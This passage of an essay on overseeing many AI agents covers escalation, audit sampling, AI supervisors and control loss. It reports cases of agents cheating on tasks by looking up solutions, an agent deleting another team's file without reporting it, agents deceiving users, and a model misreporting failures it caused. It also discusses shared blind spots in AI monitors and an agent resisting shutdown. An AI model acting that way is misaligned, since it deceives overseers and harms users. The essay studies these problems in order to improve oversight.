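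Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The number of interventions can fall because agents improve or because people pay less attention, and it can rise for the opposite reasons, so it isn't enough on its own to show that supervision is good.

Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval. This suggests that the model can detect to some extent when a task is difficult. It doesn't show that the model asks in the cases where it would otherwise go wrong, and Anthropic notes that some of the questions may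 be unnecessary.

In a separate sample of actions by its customers' agents, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. A supervisor would probably want more involvement in complex tasks, but these have many more steps, so approving each one quickly becomes impractical. Anthropic therefore argues against laws that would require a human to approve every action. It has a commercial reason to argue this because it sells agents, but the 3.6 seconds per request in the refund office also supports this conclusion for high-volume work.

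### What to put in an escalation

How long an escalation takes depends partly on how the agent writes it. If the agent writes "Problem with this order, please advise", the supervisor has to open the case and work out what is wrong. It is better for the agent to state the decision it needs and what will happen without it.

| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approve a $640 refund for a broken lamp, or send a replacement? |
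| Reason for asking | The refund is over $200 |
| Deadline | 5 p.m. today, when the carrier stops accepting claims |
| Reversibility | Nobody can recall the refund, but the office can cancel a replacement until it ships |
| If nobody answers | File the claim, hold the refund and tell the customer to expect a decision tomorrow |
| Urgency | Low, because filing the claim by itself meets the deadline |

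The agent should choose a safe default action in case nobody answers, and the supervisor should approve such defaults in advance. Otherwise, a message like "if I don't hear from you, I will send the money" turns a request for consent into management by exception.

Agents often misjudge urgency, as the juice-box comparison suggested, partly because an agent handling one refund doesn't see the other 39 agents' requests. Models' stated confidence is also often inaccurate, as Reid and colleagues point out, so the supervisor can't rely on an agent's claim to be sure.

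Agents should report facts, such as the deadline, the amount and whether anyone can undo the action, and software should rank all requests by one rule. If a $5,000 payment will go to a doubtful bank account in 20 minutes, that request should come before a request about a broken lamp, even if both agents marked theirs as urgent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes overseeing agents as a problem of allocating attention, whereas overseeing conventional software is mostly a matter of giving commands.

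The supervisor also needs to see some of the evidence, because an agent that has misunderstood a case will summarize it wrongly. Auto mode's designers kept Claude's own explanations from the model that checks its actions, so that Claude could not persuade it to make a bad decision. A human has less time to review cases without the agent's summary, but the request can at least show the customer's message and photograph next to it.

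### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

Companies that run driverless vehicles already use escalation on a large scale. Their cars and trucks contact a remote assistant, a person in an office, when a situation is unclear. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that a truck must remain safe even if no assistant answers, for example by pulling off the freeway.

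Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the most detailed staffing figures. In February 2026, the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 vehicles that provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, though the vehicles may not all be on the road at once.

According to Waymo's letter to the senator, a car that encounters something ambiguous sends a specific question, and software passes it to any available assistant trained for that type of question. The car keeps driving or waits safely in the meantime. Assistants answer in seconds on average and then return to the pool, so they don't each watch a group of 43 cars. The car can reject the advice, and in most cases the car resolves the question before the assistant answers.

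In a shared pool, nobody sits idle while a colleague has several requests waiting. A company with several supervisors of AI agents could also pool requests, provided each one contains enough information for someone new to the case to answer it. Zoox, another taxi company, also monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available taxis if necessary. The refund office could likewise stop giving agents new cases when the queue gets too long.

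The ratio of 43 to one doesn't show how much help the cars need. At 400,000 rides a week, each assistant on duty covers about 34 rides an hour. If each answer took 30 seconds and assistants were busy 70% of the time, each could answer 84 requests an hour, or about two and a half per ride. The cars could therefore need help on every ride or hardly ever, and the staffing figures would be the same. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reported that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of performance. Without the intervention rate, outsiders can't judge whether 70 assistants are enough.

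A human answer can also be wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, described one case in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash.

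The car had stopped in a safe place and asked a short, clear question, so the escalation worked well. But the person who answered made an error, and the car didn't reject the advice. For agents, this is a reason to check important answers against other evidence. If the supervisor approves a payment to an account that the bank lists as closed, the payment system should still refuse it.

### Errors that raise no flag

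Escalation can only bring the supervisor cases that an agent doubts or a check flags. An agent that is confidently wrong doesn't ask for help, and a check may have no rule for a problem that nobody anticipated. In the drone simulation, the computer's conditions for firing did not cover a target that commanders had just cancelled. In the refund office, a customer might return one of two lamps and get a refund for both. The agent is sure of its answer, the amount is under $200 and both lamps are on the order, so the case looks normal.

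The supervisor's work may even get easier as new errors appear. Suppose half of the office's 24 daily errors now come from a new type of fraud, which the check flags no more often than good cases. The check would catch about ten errors a day instead of 19 and miss about 14 instead of five. But it would flag 69 cases instead of 78, so the supervisor would have a shorter queue while the office lost more money.

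People outside the system sometimes notice what it misses. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened its investigation of Waymo's cars and school buses after it identified a media report of a car passing a stopped bus in Atlanta in September 2025 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing illegally, reported several more incidents. Customers also alert the refund office to errors by complaining, but only about errors that hurt them. A customer who receives too little money will probably write in, but one mistakenly refunded for two lamps probably won't.

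For the same reason, the supervisor can't tell from the flagged cases alone that the check catches 80% of errors. The queue contains the same 19 errors whether the check missed five others or fifty. To estimate how many it missed, someone has to examine a random sample of the unflagged cases.

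## Auditing a sample of the work

An audit covers cases that nobody flagged, so only a random sample of them gives a fair estimate of what the escalation rules miss. The supervisor has to decide how to choose the sample, whether to read only the results or the full record of steps, whether to audit before or after the work goes out, and what to do about any errors.

### What twelve audits a day can show

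In the refund office, the supervisor has 48 minutes left each day after reviewing the flagged cases, enough for 12 audits, or 240 in a month of 20 working days. The check leaves 1,122 cases unflagged each day, and about five of them are wrong. At that rate, 240 random audits should find about one error on average, and none in roughly a third of months.

A month without errors is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a share p of the unflagged cases is wrong, the chance that n random audits find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

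p = 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happens because they have not yet seen it. If 240 audits find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.25%, or about 14 errors a day, nearly three times the true number. If the audits find one error, the best estimate is about five errors a day, but the 95% confidence interval runs from almost none to 26.

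The same figures show how little the supervisor knows about the automatic check. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among cases that nobody reviews:

overall error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) / (1 − share of cases reviewed).

For the office's check, this is 2% × 20% / 93.5%, or about 0.43%, which matches five errors in 1,122 cases. The supervisor has to work backward from the audits to the share of errors caught. The check catches 19 errors a day. If it missed 14 a day, it would be catching 58% of errors instead of 80%, and a month of audits that finds no errors can't rule that out.

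Rare faults are much harder to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases, the supervisor would need about 30,000 audits, which would take 2,500 working days, or about ten years. By then the fault would have affected about 280 cases.

With 12 audits among 1,122 unflagged cases, each case has about a 1 in 94 chance of an audit. A fault, whether rare or common, therefore affects an average of 94 cases before an audit finds one, and 280 before the chance of finding it reaches 95%. The office can survive 280 wrong refunds of $20 but perhaps not 280 payments to a thief's account, so the supervisor should use permissions to prevent the worst errors and audits to measure the ordinary ones.

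### Random and risk-weighted samples

A supervisor who wants to find more errors can audit the riskiest cases more often. In stratified sampling, the supervisor divides the cases into groups, or strata, takes a random sample from each, and weights the results by group size.

The unflagged cases can be grouped by the scores the check gave them. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier to set the threshold, the 112 unflagged cases with the highest scores contain about three of the day's five missed errors, and the other 1,010 contain about two. The table compares four ways to divide a month's 240 audits between these two groups. The last column gives the standard error, roughly how far the estimate of daily missed errors would typically be from the true number.

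| High-score cases audited | Other cases audited | Errors the audits should find | Standard error (errors a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random from all cases | | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| 70 | 170 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| 120 | 120 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 240 | 0 | 6.4 | No estimate for the other cases |

Auditing 70 high-score cases and 170 others gives the most precise estimate, which would take about 340 purely random audits to match. Auditing only high-score cases finds the most errors but gives no information about the other 1,010 cases a day, which might include a new kind of fraud.

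Weighting the results matters as much as splitting the sample. Suppose the 70 audits of high-score cases find two errors and the 170 audits of other cases find none. Multiplying each group's error rate by its number of cases gives 112 × 2/70 + 1,010 × 0/170, or about three errors a day. Applying the unweighted rate of 2/240 to all 1,122 cases would give about nine.

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested stratified audits on thousands of multiple-choice questions with known answers. They grouped a model's answers by its stated confidence, checked a sample from each group, and estimated the model's overall accuracy, which was 80.5%. With 200 audits, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of audits, but 2.46 when larger groups got proportionally more. A simple random sample of 200 would have had an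 error of about 2.8 points, so auditing every group equally was less accurate than not grouping the answers. Most of the models were overconfident, but this didn't bias the estimates, because the method uses confidence only to sort the answers.

A supervisor often doesn't know in advance where the errors are. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a pilot audit checked 350 LinkedIn records that a model had labelled. The model had missed 62 cases and wrongly flagged only 8, so the next audits went to unflagged records. The refund office could start the same way, with a month of simple random audits.

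Audit findings can also be used to adjust the threshold for review. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a person reviews every decision with a confidence score below a threshold and spot-checks the others at random. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold, so the person reviews more cases, while an error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. Because spot checks are rare, each error they find is given more weight, so if one case in 94 is spot-checked, one error counts as 94.

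Over time, this keeps the share of errors that escape review close to a chosen target, even if the confidence scores are poor or the agents' behaviour changes. The distance from the target is at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / n,

where η sets how far the threshold moves after an error, γ is the chance of a spot check and n is the expected number of errors so far, including those nobody found. In the office, 1/γ is 94 and the agents make 480 errors a month. After a month, that term alone allows the share to be almost 20 percentage points off target, and after a year of 6,000 errors it still allows about 1.6 points. Gibbs and colleagues' safety tests had error rates of 21% and 30%, so the threshold could adjust much faster than it would at the office's 2%. Their method also assumes that the auditor is always right.

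The supervisor might instead ask a model to judge every case and use human audits only to measure how often that judge is wrong. Choi and colleagues calculated that, even under favourable assumptions, this would require fewer human audits than auditing the answers directly in only six of 56 pairings of one model with another as its judge. On a harder test that included images, it would do so in none. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends random human audits as the default wherever there is a budget for them, because their validity depends on how the evaluator draws the sample, not on how good a model is.

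### Reading the result or the full record

An auditor can review only the result, to check whether the refund was correct, or also review the record, using the log to see how the agent decided.

An overseer who checks only an agent's answers can miss cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on 23 computer-security puzzles and examined the record of every attempt. When the instructions did not mention cheating, 78 of 210 correct answers (37.1%) involved it, usually because the agent had looked up a published solution.

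Records take much longer to read. The attempts averaged about 111 messages, and the model that read them first tended to miss signs of cheating in the longest ones. The researchers therefore added an automatic search for suspicious patterns and had a person settle the remaining disagreements. The UK's AI Security Institute also uses a model to read full records. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

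If reading a full record took 12 minutes in the refund office, the supervisor could read only four a day. A mixture would be better, such as nine ordinary audits and one full record a day. Twenty full records a month give a 95% chance of noticing a bad habit only if it appears in at least 14% of cases, but that is enough to discover that the agents rarely open the customer's photograph. The supervisor should spend a larger share of the time on full records when the result shows little about how the work was done, as with a search of a sanctions list.

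### When to audit and what to do about an error

The office sends small refunds to the bank at the end of the day, so the supervisor can audit them before the money goes out. By itself, this prevents only about one wrong payment a month, since 12 audits rarely include an error. The larger benefit is that when an audit finds one, the supervisor can hold similar payments in the same batch.

Some errors can be seen only later, such as a refund for two lamps when the customer sends back only one. The supervisor could therefore include a few cases from several weeks earlier in each day's audits, since the warehouse and the carrier will have added their records by then.

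When an audit finds an error, correcting that case is the least useful response, because the supervisor audits only one unflagged case in 94 and there are probably dozens of similar errors in the rest. After finding a double refund for the lamps, the supervisor should search the logs for every order where the office refunded more items than the warehouse received. The search may take a few minutes and find more errors than a year of random audits. The supervisor can then have the payment system check the number of items refunded against the number received before it pays.

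It also helps to decide in advance how many errors should prompt a wider investigation, because a busy supervisor can explain away each error as a one-off. If the agents' error rate hasn't changed, 240 random audits a month would find four or more errors in only about 2% of months. Four errors are therefore a good reason to suspect that the error rate has risen, although a serious increase could still produce fewer.

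Audits can also reveal the new type of fraud that shortened the supervisor's queue while the office lost more money. In that example, the supervisor had 69 flagged cases a day instead of 78, which left time for 21 audits instead of 12. That is 420 audits a month, which would find about five errors, compared with about two at the old error rate. A supervisor who took the shorter queue as good news and stopped auditing would miss this warning.

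### Faults that all the agents share

A fault that all the agents share is easier to find in a sample, but it also does its damage much faster.

Suppose one of the 40 agents has a damaged settings file and gets a tenth of its cases wrong, or three a day, and the check flags none of them. The supervisor would need about 93 working days for a 95% chance of finding one of these errors. If a badly worded rule caused the same fault in all 40 agents, they would get 120 cases a day wrong, and the supervisor would probably find one within three days. Either way, about 280 customers would have received the wrong refund by then, and with the shared fault, perhaps before the first complaint arrived.

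Faults may be more likely to spread through text that every agent reads, such as a shared rulebook, than through a shared model. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether a model tends to get the same groups of questions right or wrong together. Ali detected no pattern when the model answered each question independently, but one appeared when all the questions in a run shared the same worked examples in the prompt, or the same random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. The test used benchmark questions, not office work.

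Models from different companies share errors too, so an auditor should not skip a case because two models agree on it. On one leaderboard in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, although the comparison covered only 46 questions.

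Shared faults also limit how long an audit remains valid. The rule of three assumes that the unaudited cases come from the same process as the audited ones, and a new model or a revised rulebook changes that process for every agent at once. Last month's 240 clean audits are then very weak evidence about tomorrow's cases. After such a change, the supervisor could let the agents handle only 90 cases on the first day and review all of them. If all 90 are correct, the error rate after the change is probably below 3.3%. Capping the first day at 90 cases also means that a serious shared fault would affect at most 90 customers before the review.

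### Cheating rates differ between models

The number of audits a supervisor needs also depends on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A supervisor who checked only the free space would have missed the problem.

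The table shows some of the rates that Gray Swan and Faisal reported and, for each rate, how many random audits would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one example.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 15 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4 |

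At 12 audits a day, the supervisor would probably notice cheating by Gemini 3.8 Flash on the first morning, but might need six weeks to notice cheating by GPT-6.2 Astra. These calculations assume that each audit covers the full record and that the auditor recognizes cheating.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Refund cases may offer more or fewer temptations than Gray Swan's scenarios. The supervisor can therefore use the rates to choose a model and plan the first audits, but has to measure the office's own rate.

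### Do audits deter agents?

Audits of people work partly by deterrence. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational person breaks a rule only if the gain exceeds the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty. Any penalty above $4,700 would deter a clerk who could gain $50 from a false refund and faced a 1 in 94 chance of an audit. Losing a job usually costs more than that, so even rare audits might keep the clerk honest.

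Becker's logic isn't fully reliable even for people. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites a study of daycare centres that began fining parents for collecting their children late. More parents came late, because they saw the fine as a price for extra time. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) notes that research on crime has found the certainty of being caught to matter more than the severity of the penalty, which weakens the case for relying on a few audits and a harsh punishment.

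*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or imprisonment could deter them. Giving them these values could make matters worse, because an agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that cared about its freedom might resist being shut down.

However, agents do respond to warnings. Kouremetis and colleagues found that agents tried to cheat on 33.0% of tasks when given no instruction about cheating, and on 18.6% when the prompt told them to solve the puzzle legitimately. A harsher prompt, which warned that someone was monitoring the test, threatened automatic failure and listed the forbidden actions, reduced attempts to 8.5%. More than half of the total reduction therefore came from a plain instruction with no threat, and the list may account for much of the rest.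 Under the harsher prompt, agents searched the web for solutions far less often but looked for answers inside the test system slightly more often.

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents shared a chat, and some of them learned that a human auditor reviewed it. Those agents posted about their own tasks twice as often, mostly to report a test that contradicted their instructions. They also cheated slightly less, but that comparison was exploratory. The agents may have seen the auditor as someone to report problems to rather than a threat. If a person does read the agents' reports, a supervisor could encourage reporting by telling the agents so.

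A sentence in a prompt can therefore change what agents do, but this differs from the deterrence Becker described. An agent that starts each case with no memory of last month's audits can't learn from them that cheating is risky. The audits improve the agents' work only if the supervisor uses the findings to change the model, its rules or its permissions. One such change corrects all 40 agents at once, whereas punishing one clerk may have little effect on the other 39.

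### Work that is easy to audit

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, raised a broader objection in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. He argued that auditors often examine an organization's systems of control instead of the work itself, and that organizations respond by producing the records auditors look for. This makes them auditable but not necessarily good at their work.

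Agents could do this more easily than any organization Power studied, because they write fluent records with almost no effort. If the refund rules require a reason for each decision, every case will contain a plausible reason. An auditor who checks that the reason field is filled in will find perfect compliance, even if the agents write the reasons after deciding.

A good reply to this objection is that software can log what an agent actually did, whereas Power's auditors often had to rely on documents that people had prepared for them. If an agent writes that it examined the customer's photograph, the auditor can check whether it opened the file. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which agents overstepped their instructions or deceived people. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring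 or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, a collection of known incidents would probably leave out any agent that had successfully erased the evidence.

Part of Power's objection still applies even with logs. They show that the agent opened the photograph, but not whether it judged the damage sensibly, and an audit form can leave out qualities that nobody has found a way to measure. The supervisor can also turn audits into a ritual by completing 240 forms a month and filing them without acting on them. The office's audits should find about 12 errors a year, so someone judging the supervisor's work could ask to see those cases and what the supervisor changed after each one.

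## Putting AI supervisors between the human and the agents

A human who runs out of time to supervise every agent can hand part of the job to AI supervisors. The human then directs one or a few models, which assign work to the agents, check it, answer questions and refer whatever they can't settle to the human. The human deals with far fewer subordinates but learns about most of the work second-hand.

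### A company with one human and two levels of AI supervisors

Groth had this structure at Cindori by October 2026. He divides the business into "lanes", such as one app, marketing or customer support. Each lane has an AI supervisor that builds nothing itself. It gives each bug fix or new feature to an agent that works in its own copy of the code, so several agents can change one app without overwriting each other's work. A newly started agent then reviews the change before it goes into the app.

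Another AI supervisor oversees the lanes. It sends new work to the right lane, keeps a company-wide list of open work, follows up on anything that has stalled, and sends Groth one digest each morning of what needs his attention. He makes decisions about taste, direction and money himself.

Groth's first version, which ran in OpenAI's Codex app for about a month, worked less well. He often opened individual agents' threads himself because the AI supervisors didn't coordinate them well enough. He then moved the same setup to Claude Opus 5.5 and credited the new model with the improvement. Commits to one of his apps, Backdrop, rose from 82 in the week of September 21 to 1,516 in the week of October 5.

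This is one user's account, and commits measure activity, not quality. Some of the increase may also come from smaller commits, because Groth used to work on something for a day or more before committing it. He still describes himself as the bottleneck.

### How many questions reach the human

The economist Luis Garicano explained how layers save an expert's time in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). In his model, workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest to a specialist, who passes the rarest ones to somebody higher up. If h is the time one question takes relative to one task, then

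span = 1 / (h × share of problems passed up).

With h = 0.25, a specialist can answer four questions in the time a worker needs for one task. If workers refer 10% of their problems to the specialist, 40 workers produce those four questions, so the span is 40. If they refer 5%, the span is 80.

One level higher, the subordinates are AI supervisors, whose own work is answering questions. If a question takes equally long to answer at both levels, h is 1, and one human could oversee ten supervisors who each pass 10% of their questions up to the human. With 40 agents per supervisor, only 1% of the 400 agents' problems would reach the human.

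In the refund office, an agent closes 30 cases in six hours, or one every 12 minutes, and the human takes 4 minutes to review a case, so h in this formula is one third. If 10% of cases go up to the human, the span is 30, which matches the earlier table of cases that rules settle. With 1,000 agents, the office would handle 30,000 cases a day, but the human could still decide only 90, so the agents and AI supervisors would have to settle the other 99.7%.

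In Garicano's theory, companies have layers because knowledge is expensive, and it makes no sense to train every worker to handle rare problems. Something similar applies when a strong model costs more to run than a weak one. *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* (Jozefiak, 2026) describes a personal setup in which Claude Fable 5 directs the work and smaller models do most of it. But if the AI supervisor and the agents run on the same model, the supervisor has no extra training. Its advantage is that it can see all the agents' work, so it may notice that two of them have promised the same customer different things.

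The model also assumes that workers know when they can't solve a problem, and agents often don't. Suppose 10% of cases need a decision from above but the agents escalate only 5%. Garicano's formula with h = 0.25 then gives a span of 80 instead of 40, and the agents guess at half of the cases they should have escalated. Agents ask fewer questions whether they have become more capable or only more confident, so a drop in questions alone isn't enough reason for the human to add agents.

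### What gets lost between levels

Layers also weaken the boss's control, as Oliver Williamson, another economist, described in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). Each manager passes on only part of what the boss intended, and the losses multiply from level to level. Williamson used this "control loss" to explain why companies can't grow without limit.

The table assumes that each link between two levels preserves 90% of an intention. It shows how much reaches 1,000 agents with different spans.

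| Span | Links from human to agent | AI supervisors | Intention preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 200 | 66% |
| 10 | 3 | 110 | 73% |
| 32 | 2 | 32 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 90% |

Wider spans look better here because they need fewer levels, which is one side of the contradiction Simon criticized in management proverbs. But a busier supervisor may explain and check less. If widening the span from 10 to 32 reduced the share preserved at each link from 90% to 85%, about 72% would reach the agents, slightly less than with the narrower span.

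Reports also lose information on the way up. If each link preserves 90% of the meaning, only 53% is left after an agent's question passes up through three links and the answer comes back through the same three. A human who can open the original case avoids most of this loss.

The 90% is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure for AI supervisors. Williamson's model fits agents poorly in one respect, because software can copy an instruction exactly, so all 1,000 agents can read the human's own words. The loss comes when an AI supervisor divides the work and writes its own briefs. "Be generous to customers whose parcels were late" might become "approve late-parcel claims", and the agent that reads the brief can't tell that the human meant only genuine claims. Giving agents the original instruction along with the brief would prevent some of these mistakes.

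Losses also don't simply multiply when every level runs on the same model. If that model misreads an instruction, it may repeat the mistake at each level. The second and third links then add little to the error, but all 1,000 agents make the same one.

### A model of team size and rewards

Garicano and Williamson wrote about people. In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, Ray (2025) applied the economics of incentives to AI agents and asked how many to put in a team and how strongly to reward them.

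In the basic model, a designer runs n identical agents and sees only a noisy measure of their total effort. Each agent receives a fixed payment plus a share b of the measured output. A larger share encourages more effort but exposes the agent to more noise, and the agents dislike uncertain pay. The best share for a given team is

b = q / (1 + r × c × G(n) × σ²),

where q is the value of a unit of output, r is the agents' dislike of risk and c is their cost of effort. The noise has a variance of G(n) × σ², and Ray assumes that G grows faster than the team does.

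If G(n) = n², q = 1 and r × c × σ² = 0.01, the best team has ten agents and b is 0.5. If the variance of the noise then quadruples and the designer keeps all ten agents, the best b falls to 0.2. But the designer can do better by cutting the team to five, which returns the best b to 0.5. Ray proved that when G is a power of n, such as n², the optimal team size changes with the environment while the agents' incentives stay constant. For other forms of G, incentives change somewhat, but less than they would with a fixed team.

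Ray then added an AI supervisor that can spend resources to reduce the noise. Its pay depends on the same noisy measure, so it has a reason to monitor well. An AI supervisor that monitors at lower cost makes a larger team worthwhile. When G(n) = n², halving the cost of monitoring doubles the best team size. The designer does adjust the AI supervisor's incentive to the environment, weakening it when performance becomes harder to measure, because the team is then smaller and needs less monitoring.

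Using an AI supervisor is most worthwhile when uncertainty is moderate. If output is easy to measure, a mechanical check is enough, and if it is extremely hard to measure, motivating the supervisor takes more than it is worth. By the same reasoning, the refund office could leave simple comparisons of amounts to a program.

Ray also found that the best AI supervisors should oversee the best workers. This is compatible with Jozefiak's use of a strong model to direct weaker ones, because Jozefiak was dividing work within one team, not choosing which supervisor to match with which workers. Ray assumes the designer maximizes profit, so an office that cares most about preventing harm might still put its best AI supervisor over its least reliable agents.

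All of this is theory, with no data from working agents. The agents in Ray's model adjust their effort to payments and avoid risk, but the agents in the refund office receive no pay and don't by default value money, as the discussion of deterrence noted. Ray suggests that risk aversion could stand for safety preferences or operating constraints, for example when a low payoff would use up an agent's computing budget. That makes the assumption of risk aversion easier to accept but doesn't show that real agents behave this way.

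The limit on team size also depends on how the noise grows as agents are added. If each agent's noise were independent, the variance would grow in proportion to the team's size, and the basic model would set no limit. If all the agents made the same errors, the variance would grow with the square of the team's size, as in the example. Ray's advice to shrink the team when results become hard to measure is therefore more plausible for agents that share errors than for agents with unrelated errors. The office can't use this advice to decide whether an AI supervisor should have ten agents or forty.

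### When the AI supervisor misses the same things

An AI supervisor may miss a mistake because it would have made the same one. Researchers have also found that models often favour their own answers when judging. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model that prefers its own answer may be right, but the preference does harm when the answer is wrong. An AI supervisor with this bias might reject a human's correction, or approve an agent's weak report because it resembles what the supervisor would have written.

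An AI supervisor may also lack the skill to judge the work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. The test measured how well the models did the work themselves, not how often one copy of a model approves another copy's errors.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models in an earlier round of Epoch's tests. GPT-6 Astra set the models' token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An AI supervisor that gives its agents too little time or access could likewise blame them for failures it caused, and the human would receive a confident summary that misidentified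 the problem.

MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment that gives more direct evidence of shared blind spots. Auditor models read another model's internal activity and put it into words so that an investigator could look for hidden behaviours. One group of audited models had a quirk about Italian food and another had one about submarines. The researchers gave some auditors one of these quirks and left a control auditor with neither.

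| Auditor | Accuracy on Italian-food models | Accuracy on submarine models |
|---|---|---|
| No quirk | About 0.65 | About 0.7 |
| Italian-food quirk | About 0.19 | About 0.7 |
| Submarine quirk | About 0.57 | About 0.03 |

Each auditor did reasonably well on the other quirk and very badly on its own quirk, across seven ways of training the quirks. These figures show that an auditor can be competent in general and nearly useless at catching a fault it shares. They don't predict how many refund errors an AI supervisor would miss, because the base model was small, the quirks were artificial, and the auditors read internal activity instead of finished work.

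Agents may also learn to satisfy the AI supervisor instead of serving the human's purpose. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which might not match what the user wants. If an AI supervisor approves replies for being thorough and polite, agents could send thorough, polite replies and still refund the wrong amount.

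Same-model checking can still be useful. The phased organization that did so well in Lattimer and colleagues' mathematics experiments included a checking team that ran on the same model as the rest. Checking can catch errors that a model makes only some of the time, but it helps much less with errors that the model makes every time.

### Checking the AI supervisor's work

One remedy is to use a different model for the AI supervisor or for a second reviewer. Suppose that 12 of the refund office's 24 daily errors are slips and the other 12 come from a misunderstanding shared by every copy of the agents' model. An AI supervisor running on that model catches 90% of the slips and none of the shared errors, so about 13 errors get through. Adding a second copy that is equally good at finding slips leaves about 12. Adding instead a different model that catches only 60% of each type leaves about five.

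A weaker reviewer can thus be more useful than another copy of a strong one. The real gain would probably be smaller, because models from different companies share some errors too. The human also has to spend time settling the reviewers' disagreements. If they disagree on 5% of the 1,200 cases, deciding those 60 takes four of the human's six hours.

Tests that don't rely on a model's judgment avoid some of these problems. In Epoch's pilot experiment, a simple program could have stopped the work when more than a few runs came back empty. The refund office's comparison of refunds with returned items is another such test. These tests are independent only if their standard comes from outside the agent being tested. If an agent follows a mistaken rule that customers can't return opened parcels and writes its own test, the test will probably contain the same mistake. A person should therefore choose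 what the important tests measure, even if a model writes the code.

The human also has to audit the AI supervisor. Random samples still work, but they should include work that the AI supervisor sent back to an agent and questions that it answered without passing them to the human. If the AI supervisor rejects good work, it causes delays, even though the finished cases may look perfect. The human or a simple program should draw the sample from the logs, because a sample chosen by the AI supervisor would leave out the cases it didn't recognize as doubtful.

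Errors are so rare in the refund office that random audits would need years to collect 50 that the AI supervisor missed. The human can estimate the supervisor's catch rate sooner by planting errors. The human could take 50 errors from old cases, change the names and amounts, and mix them into the work that the supervisor reviews. If the supervisor catches 40, its estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 90%. Planted errors test only for faults that somebody already knows about, so they can't replace the random sample. The office must also make sure that no planted refund gets paid.

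### The AI supervisor's mandate

An AI supervisor can use judgment on many of the questions agents might ask, so the human no longer has to write a rule for every question but does have to write down the limits of that judgment. A mandate for the refund office's AI supervisor might look like this.

| Matter | The AI supervisor may | The human decides |
|---|---|---|
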